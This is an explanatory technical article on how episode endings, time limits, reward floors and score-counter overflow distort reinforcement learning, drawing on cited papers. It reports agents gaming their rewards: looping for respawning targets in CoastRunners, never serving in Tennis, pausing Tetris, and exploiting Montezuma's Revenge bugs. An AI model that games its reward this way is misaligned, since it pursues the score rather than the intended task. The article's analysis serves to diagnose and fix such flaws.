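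A survival bonus of 0.2 would also bring this robot's total up to zero, but the robot would keep collecting it after learning to walk. The floor has no effect once every step has a positive total, so it doesn't reward a skilled robot for standing still. The program adds any penalty for falling after applying the floor, so a fall can still lower the robot's total.

With the floor, a robot whose total for a step is −0.2 receives the same reward, zero, as one whose total is −20, so it can't learn from that reward which movement was worse. The floor can also make a violent movement score higher than a smooth one. Suppose a smooth gait earns 0.5 on each of two steps, for a sum of 1.0. A violent lunge totals −20 on the first step and, because of the extra speed, 1.2 on the second. The lunge's true sum is −18.8, but with the floor it scores 1.2 and beats the smooth gait. The designer therefore has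 to check that a trained robot isn't concentrating its worst movements in a few steps.

### How much a lost life costs

In an Atari game with several lives, the designer has to decide whether losing one ends the episode. In the first experiments with the Arcade Learning Environment, episodes ended only when the game was over. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that this rule often makes it hard for an agent to learn how much losing a life matters.

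Discounting helps explain the difficulty. Suppose a game has five lives of 100 steps each, and the agent earns 1 point per step. Losing the first life immediately reduces the total score from 500 to 400. But the next life starts straight away, so the agent keeps earning points at the same rate and misses only those from the last 100 steps of the game, which are worth almost nothing when discounted to the start.

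| With γ = 0.99 | Discounted return before the loss | After the loss | Cost of losing the life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends when the game is over | 99.3 | 98.2 | 1.1 |
| Episode ends at the first lost life | 63.4 | 0 | 63.4 |

The 2015 DQN program ended training episodes at each lost life but used whole games for testing. This makes a death much worse for the learner, as the example shows. It should also remove the incentive to replay a level in Road Runner, because the extra points come after the episode ends. But Machado and colleagues cite evidence that ending episodes at each lost life can hurt an agent's performance. An agent trained this way has no reason to sacrifice a spare life, even when doing so would raise its score for the whole game. In a game that deducts points, the rule also lets the agent avoid further deductions by losing a life, much like the unpenalised exit from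 the room.

Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game ends, partly because the number of lives is specific to each game and they wanted to test general learning ability. Castro found that the main software libraries still had different defaults eight years later. The two that end an episode at the first lost life, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, share the code that connects an agent to the game. Because the choice can greatly change DQN's scores, a researcher who compares a new algorithm in one library with published results from another may mistake the effect of different defaults for progress.

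In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can move around a room by losing a spare life. The player starts with five lives and reappears in the same room after losing one, according to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016). *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that record the situations an agent has reached, return to a promising one and explore from there. In one version, a trained policy makes the return journey and earns a reward for each waypoint it reaches, in addition to the game's own rewards.

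This policy learned to sacrifice lives, which exposed a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment that affected the last life in Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ended the episode at the first death, but only in that game and only for the version with the trained return policy. In their other Atari experiments, episodes continued until the agent had lost all its lives. The change kept the agent away from the bug, but it also removed every legitimate use of a spare life. It also makes scores in the game harder to compare between versions of Go-Explore, because their episodes ended under different rules.

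*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another bug in the same game, previously undocumented, that lets an agent repeatedly collect a reward for handing over a key.

### Episode length in learned rewards

Kostrikov and colleagues examined two reward formulas used in adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator gives each action a rating, D, for how much it looks like the expert's. The formula −log(1 − D) encourages the agent to stay alive, as a hand-written survival bonus would, while log D encourages it to end the episode early, as a per-step penalty would.

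The size of the effect is easiest to see when the imitation is perfect. A discriminator that can't tell the agent from the expert gives a rating of 0.5. The first formula then pays about 0.69 per step and the second charges about 0.69 per step, although the behaviour is the same. Suppose the expert finishes a task in 20 steps. One agent copies the expert perfectly, another loiters for 200 steps with a rating of 0.2, and another quits after 2 steps with a rating of 0.01. With γ at 0.99 and nothing after the end of the episode, their returns are:

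| Behaviour | Return under −log(1 − D) | Return under log D |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert for 20 steps | 12.6 | −12.6 |
| Loiter for 200 steps | 19.3 | −139.4 |
| Quit after 2 steps | 0.02 | −9.2 |

The best imitator does not earn the most reward under either formula. The first favours the loiterer, and the second favours the quitter, even though the discriminator classifies the quitter as a fake 99% of the time. These figures assume fixed ratings, but in real training the discriminator keeps learning and could lower its rating of either agent. Under log D, however, the copy would come out ahead only if the discriminator rated the quitter's actions at about 0.002 or less.

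Some methods use the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. A perfect copy gets a reward of zero, so the formula has no bias once the imitation is perfect. But an agent with a D of 0.2 loses about 1.4 points per step. Agents have low D early in training, so this formula can teach them to end the episode before they have learned anything else.

The bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. If a discriminator has learned nothing and rates every action at 0.5, the agent receives 0.69 for every step under −log(1 − D), which is a survival bonus. In Humanoid-v1, an agent that learned to stay upright from this bonus alone would score about 5,000 points by the task's own reward, and a researcher might conclude that it had learned from the expert.

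Kostrikov and colleagues repair the bias by giving the absorbing state a learned reward of its own. In the example, suppose the discriminator rates the absorbing state at 0.5, because the agent and the expert both enter it. Each agent then continues to receive 0.69 per step after its episode ends under the first formula, or to lose 0.69 per step under the second:

| Behaviour | Return under −log(1 − D) | Return under log D |
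|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert for 20 steps | 69.3 | −69.3 |
| Loiter for 200 steps | 28.6 | −148.7 |
| Quit after 2 steps | 68.0 | −77.1 |

Copying the expert now scores highest under both formulas. Under the first, quitting scores almost as well, because the absorbing state looks the same however the agent reached it. Training should widen this gap. An agent that quits early spends far more of its recorded time in the absorbing state than the expert does, so the discriminator can learn to associate that state with the agent and rate it lower. If the expert never ends an episode early, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's recordings, and its rating should fall towards zero. Ending early then earns almost nothing under the first formula and brings a large penalty under the second.

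The open-source library `imitation`, which implements such algorithms, is stricter. By default, it stops with an error if training episodes differ in length, though users can switch the check off. Its developers warn that the rule for ending an episode leaks information about the reward. If episodes end when a robot falls, for instance, an algorithm that only favours long episodes will teach the robot to stay upright, whatever the expert demonstrated. A designer can give all episodes the same length by continuing each one in an absorbing state until a fixed number of steps has passed. The learned reward then also has to assign a value to the time after a fall.

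## Time limits: last-moment moves, stalling and endless loops

Giving every episode the same length removes the advantage of quitting early, but the limit can distort what an agent learns. A move that would be disastrous in a longer episode may score best on the last step, because no penalty can follow it. The agent may also use up the time by doing nothing or collecting the same small reward over and over.

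### Jumping on the last step

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) isolates last-moment moves in a two-state task called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing, or jump to state B and earn 1 point. Once in state B, it can't leave and loses 1 point on every further step until the episode stops after T steps.

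If T is 10, an agent that jumps on the first step ends with 1 − 9 = −8. Jumping on the ninth step gives 0, and jumping on the tenth gives 1. The best policy is therefore to stay for nine steps and then jump. But state A looks the same on every step, so an agent that sees only the state can't tell the tenth step from the first. The best it can do is stay for the whole episode and score 0. Jumping at random is worse, since most jumps come too early.

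To an agent that can't see the time, the limit seems to end episodes at random, and the apparent risk of an ending in any one place depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent waits in one place for a whole episode of T steps, one in T of its steps there ends the episode, but if it always moves away, none do. Its past experience of endings therefore becomes misleading as its policy changes.

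### Chasing goals that are out of reach

A second task shows how this confusion affects a learner that bootstraps. Pardo and colleagues placed an agent at random on a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying put. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The best policy is to head for the nearest goal if there is time to reach it and otherwise stay put.

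The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each cell, partly from its estimates for the next cell. It treated the time limit as a termination but couldn't see how much time was left. Next to the 50-point goal, its estimate correctly settled at 49. In cells that are not next to a goal, one move in three was the last of the episode, so the estimate v settled at an average:

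v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γ max v(s′)) + ⅓(−1),

where the maximum is over the neighbouring cells s′. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiment, and ignoring the smaller goal, this gives:

| Steps to the 50-point goal | Learned value | Best possible return with three steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 |

An agent four steps from the goal with three steps left can't reach it, but the agent sets off anyway because it estimates a value of 12 points, and it loses 3 points. Bootstrapping has spread the goal's value to cells from which the agent can't reach it in time. Pardo and colleagues note that methods that learn only from complete returns avoid this problem because they don't bootstrap. But without knowing the time, those methods still can't learn to jump at the last moment in the two-state task.

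### Hopper's dive

Pardo and colleagues also used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot from OpenAI Gym that has to move forward, in episodes of 300 steps. They gave one version of the agent the remaining time as an extra number in its observation. This version hopped efficiently, then threw itself forward just before the limit. The dive gained some distance, and the episode ended before the resulting fall could reduce the agent's reward.

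The version without the time as an input never learned to dive. With no discounting it often trained badly, and it learned to stay in one place and collect the survival bonus. If every step gives 1 point, the same upright pose has a future return of 300 at the start of the episode and 1 on the last step. An estimate that ignores the time must fall somewhere between them. With γ at 0.99, the future return starts at about 95 and is still above 63 with 100 steps left, so the returns for the same pose differ less over most of the episode.

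The dive is optimal given the reward and the time limit. Taking more risk as time runs out can also be optimal. In another of the paper's tasks, a driver stuck in a queue of cars earns 1 point for reaching an exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. One place from the exit with one step left, the driver should overtake, because that is more likely to reach the exit. With two steps left, the driver should wait once and overtake only if the car hasn't moved, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. PPO learned to adapt in this way only when its input included the time.

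A short test can also reward a fall directly. In the early 1990s Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures, and scored them by their speed over the ground in a ten-second test. He hoped for walking, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. If a creature five metres tall topples, its middle moves about 2.5 metres, an average of 0.25 metres per second over ten seconds. Over 100 seconds the same fall would average 0.025 metres per second, and even a slow walker would beat it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Sims co-wrote, collects anecdotes from such experiments, and one of its categories covers scoring rules that don't match what the experimenter intended.

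### Whether the limit belongs to the task

The right remedy depends on whether the limit is part of the task or only a way to restart the agent often and give it varied experience. Pardo and colleagues state the remedy for each case as a rule for the target y, the number towards which a learner adjusts its estimate after each step. Let r be the reward for the step, s′ the new state, v̂ the learner's estimate of future reward, and t the number of steps taken before this one. When the limit belongs to the task, the agent sees the time remaining and the rule is:

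- y = r if the episode has ended for any reason, including the limit
- y = r + γv̂(s′, T − t − 1) otherwise

The estimate now depends on the steps remaining, T − t − 1, so the same pose can have a high value early on and a low one near the end. When the limit does not belong to the task:

- y = r if the episode has ended for a reason within the task, such as a fall
- y = r + γv̂(s′) otherwise, including at the limit

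This second rule is the bootstrapping after truncation described earlier. For a robot that could earn 1 point per step forever, the correct value with γ at 0.99 is 100. If the learner wrongly treats every limit as a termination and can't see the time, its estimate settles near

1 / (1 − γ(1 − 1/T)),

which is about 67 for 200-step episodes and 91 for 1,000-step episodes. The shorter the episodes, the more the learner undervalues staying upright.

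With the second rule, Hopper learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. That is thousands of times longer than its training episodes, which were limited to 200 steps according to the paper's introduction and 300 according to the section on the experiment. Standard PPO did significantly worse in the same test, even when it trained on 1,000-step episodes.

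Bootstrapping at the time limit also helped in tasks other than Hopper. In one, a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, and training episodes of 50 steps gave the agent time to reach about one. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than the one that didn't. Bootstrapping also helped in a maze where the learner stored and reused old experience. Treating the limit as a termination made learning much worse as the store grew, because old records reflected how an earlier policy had met the limit. With bootstrapping, the size of the store made almost no difference.

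Either remedy can backfire if the designer misjudges the task. A real robot that has learned to dive after 300 steps will fall over if its owner lets it run for longer. An agent that bootstraps at the end of a timed race will save effort for time it won't have. Bootstrapping also relies on a good value estimate for the state where the episode stopped. If every episode starts from the same place, the agent may have seen little beyond the stopping point, so Pardo and colleagues advise varying the starting states. Designers face the same choice when a token limit cuts off a language model's answer.

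Many agents manage without either remedy. According to Pardo and colleagues, this may be because they rarely reach the limit, because the observation contains clues to the time, such as the distance covered, or because heavy discounting hides the problem. The first reason can stop applying as agents improve. Across 19 control tasks, PPO agents that couldn't see the time often kept pace at first with those that could, then levelled off once they were good enough to survive until the limit, where their returns were inconsistent.

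### Refusing to play

In the Atari game Tennis, a player who serves badly loses points, but a player can avoid losing any by never serving. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learn to do nothing in Tennis and in Pitfall, another Atari game, because random exploration brings far more penalties than rewards.

If the agent wins each point with probability p, and a point is worth 1 when won and −1 when lost, each point it plays is worth 2p − 1 on average. Not serving is therefore better whenever p is below one half. An agent early in training wins far fewer than half its points, so it learns to avoid penalties by not playing, like the agent that left the room, but without needing an exit. Bootstrapping at the time limit doesn't help either, since the correct value estimate for an agent that will never serve is 0.

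An agent can count as better than human at the game Tennis without hitting a ball. Rainbow, an algorithm that combines six improvements to DQN, scored exactly 0 in tests by Toromanoff and colleagues. A random agent scored −23.9, and the human beginner whom researchers usually take as a baseline scored −8.3. On the customary scale, where the random agent is 0% and the human is 100%, a score of 0 is about 153%.

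Some agents sit idle because they haven't learned how to start the game, not because waiting earns more reward. Many Atari games wait for the player to press a particular button at the start or after losing a life, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents that hadn't learned to press it could get stuck for a long time. More exploration should solve the problem in a game like Breakout, where an agent gains nothing by waiting. In Tennis, though, an agent has a reason to wait, because it loses points if it starts playing too early in its training.

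The computer scientist Tom Murphy used scores to teach a program to play Nintendo games, as Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* describes. In Tetris, the program dropped pieces as fast as it could for the few points each one earned, without trying to complete lines. When the next piece was about to end the game, it stalled by pausing the game.

By then every other move led to a loss, so pausing was the best move, and more practice at that position would only have reinforced that choice. A limit on game time might not have helped, because pausing also stops the game's clock. A limit on the program's own steps would have ended the run, but the program would have had the same reason to pause unless the designer also counted an unfinished game as a loss.

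### Loops that pay better than finishing

A reward that reappears after the agent collects it can be worth more than reaching the goal. Suppose a racing agent can drive a short loop in 20 steps and collect 10 points each time, while crossing the finish line earns 200 points and ends the race. The loop yields half a point per step, so looping until time runs out earns more than finishing immediately whenever more than 400 steps remain.

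An agent that can see the clock doesn't have to choose between them. If the race lasts 1,000 steps and the finish line is 100 steps away, it can loop for 900 steps and then drive to the finish. The returns depend heavily on the discount factor:

| Behaviour | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the finish | 200 | 181 | 73.9 |
| Loop until time runs out | 500 | 313 | 45.4 |
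| Loop for 900 steps, then finish | 650 | 368 | 45.4 |

With γ at 0.99, the agent should finish at once, because most of the laps are too far in the future to add much to its return. But raising γ to make the agent plan further ahead makes looping the best policy. Without discounting, a larger reward for finishing makes it less attractive to loop until the episode ends, but an agent that can see the clock still gains by looping first and finishing just before time runs out. The designer may miss this fault because the agent crosses the finish line in every episode.

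A penalty of more than half a point per step would make each lap lose points, but it would also bring back the risk that the agent quits early. The designer can instead reward each target only once, as with the walking robot that earns points only for metres it has not covered before.

The best-known real case is in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

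In Bank Heist, another Atari game, the loop was much less rewarding. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent had learned to exploit the way bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and it spent its training taking the same bonus again and again. Rainbow scored 1,563 points, about twice the human beginner's 753 but under 2% of the world record of 82,058. The CoastRunners boat exploited a flaw in the reward, since its loop outscored finishing the race. In Bank Heist, good play scores far more than the loop, but the agent never discovered how to play well. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in four other games.

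In some loops, the agent even earns back the lives it uses up. Kotaku describes an agent in the game Q*bert that jumped to its death so that an enemy would follow it. This earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat the trick for the rest of the session. Ending the episode when all lives are gone does not stop a loop like this, so a time limit is the only way to end it.

### Three ways to repeat a reward in Montezuma's Revenge

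In 2026, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* reported the Montezuma's Revenge bug mentioned earlier. When the player jumps from a rope onto a skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward in the wrong place. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and collect the reward again without limit.

The bug was especially harmful to the search method in that paper, which runs many copies of the game at once. The method regularly replaces copies that have lost a life with a duplicate of the highest-scoring one, using novelty only to break ties. A copy that keeps selling the same key will eventually have the highest score, and its duplicates will then take over the search. The researchers therefore added a check that runs whenever a copy earns a reward. If the screen shows the room with the bug and the last four frames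 show the tell-tale jump, the program treats the copy as dead.

Players already knew of a second loop, in a treasure room where a sequence of actions yields rewards of 1,000 points indefinitely. The researchers discarded from their evaluation any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. An agent that stopped after 29 would still keep 29,000 extra points, about 15% of the paper's average score of 196,312. The rule also would not exclude a loop that mixed in a reward of another size. But the researchers applied the rule only when measuring scores, so training didn't push the agent to get around it.

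The researchers allowed a third kind of repetition. Some of their highest-scoring agents moved back and forth between the first room and its neighbour while they waited for the key to reappear, which sometimes let them complete a level faster. The paper calls this a feature of the game because some levels require collecting that key several times. The researchers blocked a bug that also relied on the reappearing key. A program that flagged every repeated reward or long wait would have rejected both the bug and the accepted strategy.

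### How a cap changes the score

The limit on an Atari episode also affects what researchers report. The developers of the Arcade Learning Environment included a cap so that a few games would be sure to end. Machado and colleagues set it to 5 minutes of play, whereas most later papers use 30. Toromanoff and colleagues measured the same trained Rainbow agents under both caps, and with no cap apart from a practical limit of 100 hours:

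| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | Still scoring after 100 hours |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Bank Heist | 1,563 | 1,563 | 1,563 |

The cap largely determines the score in Atlantis and Enduro but makes no difference in Bank Heist, so the game itself must have stopped the Bank Heist loop within five minutes.

A cap can also hide which agent is better. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that three leading algorithms had almost identical published scores in Atlantis because all three survived until time ran out. Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of Rainbow, scored slightly more than Rainbow in Atlantis after 5 minutes and slightly less after 30, but these differences are weak evidence of skill. In Asteroids, both caps showed that Rainbow-IQN was better, but its lead was much larger under the longer cap. Rainbow scored 1,717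 under every cap, while Rainbow-IQN scored 18 times as much in 5 minutes and 93 times as much in 30. Without a cap, Rainbow-IQN was still playing after 100 hours.

Human records make the comparison even harder because players set them over several hours. At its scoring rate in 30-minute games, Rainbow would need about six hours to reach the Atlantis record of 10.6 million. Under a 30-minute cap, even an agent that plays as well as Rainbow and never dies looks far worse than the best human.

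In *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018) discovered by accident that an episode limit was capping their agent's score in Atlantis. The agent, BDQN, uses its uncertainty about each action to decide what to explore. Its score repeatedly jumped to about 3 million and stopped rising because it had reached the limit built into OpenAI Gym. When they removed the limit, the score rose from 3.24 million to 62 million.

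Even the lower figure, 3.24 million points, is more than the published score of 2.3 million that Toromanoff and colleagues thought nobody could reach in 30 minutes. At Rainbow's scoring rate, it would take nearly two hours, so Gym's limit was probably much longer than 30 minutes. The comparison algorithm in the BDQN paper scored 39,700, so BDQN's advantage was about 82-fold with the limit and about 1,560-fold without it. Neither ratio is a stable measure of how much better BDQN explores.

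BDQN learned from a store of its most recent million steps, and once the cap was lifted, a single very long game filled half of that store with situations from late in the game. The agent became excellent at those situations but forgot some of what it knew about the beginning. After losing one such game, it quickly lost several more before it recovered and reached 30 million. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar suggest using a larger store or saving fewer steps from late in a game.

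### Limiting time without reward

Toromanoff and colleagues would prefer no cap on episode length, but emulator bugs rule that out. In BattleZone, and less often in Yar's Revenge, the game can freeze so that even 20 hours of random actions earn no reward and don't end the episode. One freeze can ruin a training run. They therefore propose a maximum stuck time, which ends an episode after 5 minutes without reward, in both training and testing. An agent that keeps scoring can play for up to 100 hours.

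This rule deals well with frozen games, and it lets an agent get credit for playing skilfully for hours. It does little about stalling and nothing about looping, so they are too generous when they say that it also solves the other problems they describe and puts all scores on the same basis.

An agent that doesn't serve in Tennis triggers the limit, but it loses nothing when the episode ends, because its score stays at 0, which is better than it would get by playing badly. Rainbow's scores of 0 in Tennis and Pitfall come from agents trained under this rule. The rule does save time, since an idle game stops after 5 minutes instead of 30. To change the agent's behavior, the designer would have to penalize stalling, for instance by awarding the point to the opponent if the agent doesn't serve in time.

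A looping agent never triggers the limit, because each lap brings a reward and restarts the clock. In these experiments an agent chose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. At that rate, the loop worth 10 points per 20 steps would earn 2,250 points in 5 minutes, 13,500 in 30 minutes and 2.7 million in 100 hours. For an agent trained with γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 45 points under all three limits, so the longer limit would hardly increase the incentive to loop. But it would multiply the reported score, and a reader who saw only the 2.7 million might think the agent was an expert.

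The agent can keep an episode going without a profitable loop. One small reward every few minutes is enough, and losing a point might also work, since the rule counts any reward. Agents have no reason to seek out such tricks unless staying in the game leads to more reward later. If it does, they can learn to stay just inside the limit, because it is part of the environment in which they train.

The proposal also raises the ceiling on scores without removing it. Toromanoff and colleagues give agents that are still scoring after 100 hours an infinite score, which they count as 200% of the human record when averaging. Two such agents tie however different their play, just as they did under the 30-minute cap. Very long games also give an agent time to overflow the score counter, and a single 100-hour game takes up 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the 200 million in a full training run.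 A learner with a store like BDQN's would no longer hold the start of that game by the time it ended.

The maximum stuck time is still better than a short cap for comparing agents, provided that researchers also publish scores at 5 and 30 minutes, as Toromanoff and colleagues do. If a score grows in step with the time allowed, the agent is surviving and collecting points, but it could be playing well or just repeating a loop. To tell which, someone has to watch the game or measure progress separately from the score, such as by counting levels completed or races finished.

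## Score counters and numbers that overflow

An agent that survives long enough can score more points than a game can display. Many Atari games show the score as six decimal digits, so after 999,999 the display returns to 000,000. The emulator then reports a very large loss even though the agent is playing very well. In other programs, overflow can make a very bad result look excellent.

### How fixed-width numbers wrap

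Most programs give each number a fixed amount of memory. The walking robot's four-bit counter wrapped after 15. An eight-bit counter can hold 256 values, so it wraps after 255.

A signed integer uses half of its bit patterns for negative numbers. In the usual scheme, the leftmost bit of an eight-bit integer counts as −128 instead of +128, so the range is −128 to 127. Adding 1 to 127 changes 01111111 to 10000000, which stands for −128.

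| Storage | Largest value | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six decimal digits | 999,999 | 0 |
| Unsigned 8-bit integer | 255 | 0 |
| Signed 8-bit integer | 127 | −128 |
| Signed 16-bit integer | 32,767 | −32,768 |
| Signed 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,647 | −2,147,483,648 |

In each case the error is a whole multiple of the modulus, which is the number of distinct values the storage can hold. The modulus is 1,000,000 for six decimal digits and 65,536 for a 16-bit integer. A programmer who knows the modulus can often work out the true value.

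Overflow doesn't always cause an error message. Python's ordinary integers grow as needed, but integers in the arrays of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, have a fixed width and wrap around silently. If a programmer stores rewards as signed 8-bit integers to save memory, a reward of 200 becomes 200 − 256 = −56, and clipping turns that into −1.

### A loss of a million for a good move

Suppose an agent has 999,950 points and earns 100 more. Its true score is 1,000,050, but the display reads 000,050. The emulator calculates the reward as the change in score:

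50 − 999,950 = −999,900.

Adding one million gives the correct reward, 100.

The subtraction goes wrong because the score and the reward have different widths. The emulator copies the six-digit score into a wider integer, which can hold −999,900. If it did the subtraction with six digits, the result would wrap a second time, to 100.

A simple fix is to add 1,000,000 whenever the change is below −500,000. This works if the counter has six digits and the true score never changes by more than half a million between two readings. The cut-off matters in games with penalties, because adding a million to every negative change would turn a 100-point penalty into a reward of 999,900.

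The repair can fail in other ways. If a game ends at 600,000 and the next one starts at 0, the code computes a change of −600,000 and wrongly corrects it to a reward of 400,000, so it must discard the old reading whenever a new episode begins. If the counter stops at 999,999 instead of wrapping, every further success earns a reward of 0, and the repair can't detect this because the score never drops. The repair also has to come before clipping, because clipping turns both a rollover and a small penalty into −1.

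The modulus can also be wrong. In the game Wizard of Wor, several very different programs have a best score of exactly 199,900, which suggests a limit at 200,000. If the counter wraps there, an agent that earns 200 points at 199,900 will drop to a score of 100. That change of −199,800 is too small to trigger the repair. If the cut-off were lower, the code would add a million and give a reward of 800,200 instead of 200.

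### Scores that climb to a million and then scatter

Toromanoff and colleagues encountered rollover while training Rainbow on Asterix. The agent's scores rose to one million, then suddenly dropped to random values between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million many times before it died. They saw the same pattern in other researchers' published Asterix scores for Rainbow and for Ape-X, a system that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. They also found the bug in Video Pinball and Defender.

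The scores look random because the emulator's rewards add up to the counter's final reading. An agent that truly scores 3,400,000 gets a reported score of 400,000. If its true scores are spread over several million points, the reported scores will be spread fairly evenly between zero and a million, with an average near 500,000.

A weaker agent can then appear stronger. Suppose agent A scores 900,000 in each of three games, while agent B scores 2.3 million, 3.4 million and 4.1 million. The emulator's scores average 900,000 for A and about 267,000 for B, although B's true average is about 3.3 million.

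To find the bug in other games, Toromanoff and colleagues recommend watching for very large negative rewards. None of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000, so they advise ignoring anything lower as a probable rollover. In the example above, the agent would receive 0 instead of −999,900. Its reported score would be missing the 100 points it had earned but would otherwise be right. Adding a million to the reward would recover those points, but ignoring the reward is safer when the value at which the counter rolls over is unknown.

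The rule can miss an overflow in a small counter. If a three-digit score goes from 995 to 005 after a gain of 10 points, the reward is −990, just above the threshold. The rule also can't detect an overflow until an agent plays well enough to reach the counter's limit. Before Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore, the best average score in Q\*bert under the evaluation standard they used was 26,172, so tests with agents at that level could not have shown what happens at a million points.

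### Why clipping hides the loss

Rainbow kept improving in Asterix because it learned from clipped rewards, so a rollover cost it only 1 point, like any ordinary penalty.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 collects an item worth 500 points every ten steps, and the next item will take its score from 999,500 to a million, which resets the counter to zero. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, that item gives −1 and each later one gives 1. The discounted return from playing on is about 8.5, compared with 0 if the agent avoids all further items, so it should keep collecting them. Without clipping, the return from playing on is about −995,000, so the agent should stop scoring, even though it could have gone on to earn millions of points.

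The uncorrected rewards add up to the final reading, so the undiscounted return can never exceed 999,999. An agent that maximises this return perfectly will take the score as close to a million as it can and then avoid scoring again, even without discounting.

In Asterix, clipping therefore protected the agent's training but not its reported score, which researchers calculate from the original rewards. Someone looking only at the clipped rewards would have seen nothing unusual, because a single −1 is hard to notice among about 2,000 rewards of 1. Clipping also affects what agents learn in other ways, some of them harmful.

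### Passing the human record in Montezuma's Revenge

For years, no agent scored high enough in Montezuma's Revenge to overflow the score counter. Ecoffet and colleagues found that the score rolls over when it exceeds one million, and that the Arcade Learning Environment records this as a reward of −1 million. They patched the software before training and testing their strongest version of Go-Explore, which uses some knowledge of the game, such as the agent's room and position and the keys it holds.

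This version averaged 1,731,645 points, compared with a human world record of 1.2 million. Without the patch, a game with that score would have counted as 731,645, well below the record. The record is also higher than the counter can show, so whoever verified it must have accounted for the rollover.

The patch also mattered for training. In its final training stage, this version of Go-Explore multiplies all rewards by the same number to bring them into a convenient range, rather than clipping them. This preserves their proportions, so without the patch, a rollover would still have produced a penalty 10,000 times as large as an ordinary 100-point reward, giving the agent a strong reason to keep its score below a million.

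The agent could score more than 1.7 million when games ran longer. OpenAI Gym ended each game after 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed that limit, one agent frequently scored more than 40 million in games lasting about 58 hours. An unpatched counter would have rolled over about 40 times in each of those games.

### Scores just below one million

If unclipped agents learn to avoid the rollover, their scores should gather just below a million. Many published scores do, including those of R2D2, MuZero and Agent57, three game-playing programs from DeepMind. R2D2 and Agent57 shrink large returns instead of clipping rewards. Under their formula, a gain of 100 points counts as about 9 and a loss of 999,900 as about −2,000, so a rollover is still a very large loss.

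Programs that plan ahead show the same pattern. Ayton and Asai (2022), in *Is Policy Learning Overrated?*, tested planners that use a simulator to try out sequences of actions before each move. Their own planner, Olive, learns to recognise new kinds of screen but doesn't learn a policy.

| Game | R2D2 variant | Agent57 | MuZero | Olive | Go-Explore search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 999,354 | 991,384 | 998,425 | 999,500 | 999,500 |
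| Video Pinball | 999,646 | 992,341 | 981,792 | 464,096 | 999,999 |
| Seaquest | 999,999 | 999,998 | 999,977 | 2,469 | 539,456 |
| Chopper Command | 999,900 | 999,900 | 991,040 | 37,248 | 996,220 |

The limit doesn't apply to every game. MuZero averaged 6.8 million in Asteroids, and Olive averaged 2.3 million in Atlantis. In games where scores do gather below a million, researchers may have reported only the highest score, the episodes may have ended before the rollover, or the agents may have avoided scoring more points.

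**Reporting only the highest score** explains the Go-Explore column, which shows results from the search phase, before Go-Explore trains a policy. Ecoffet and colleagues define a search's score as the highest it achieved at the end of any episode, and they average this over several searches. A search that plays a huge number of episodes will sometimes find one that ends just before the counter wraps, and it keeps that score. Its score can therefore end up just under a million without anything discouraging it from going higher. Go-Explore's figures were within 4,000 points of a million in eight games, including Q\*bert, Frostbite and Road Runner, so the limit probably affects more games than the three in which Toromanoff and colleagues found it.

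The other columns are averages over many games. Each of the R2D2 variant's scores is its best average from any stage of training, taken over 50 consecutive games in each of three training runs. Choosing the best stage raises the reported scores, but a single rollover to zero among those 150 games would still lower the average by nearly 6,700 points. The variant's average of 999,354 in Asterix is too high for any of those games to have rolled over to zero.

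Ayton and Asai report that Olive's average and maximum scores over 50 games of Asterix were both 999,500, so every game must have ended on that score.

Chopper Command and Seaquest may end or stop counting when the score reaches its maximum. This could explain why Agent57 and the R2D2 variant both averaged exactly 999,900 in Chopper Command. A time limit can't explain identical scores, because some episodes would reach it with, say, 940,000 points and others with 970,000. In Asterix, play continues after the counter wraps, as Rainbow's scores show.

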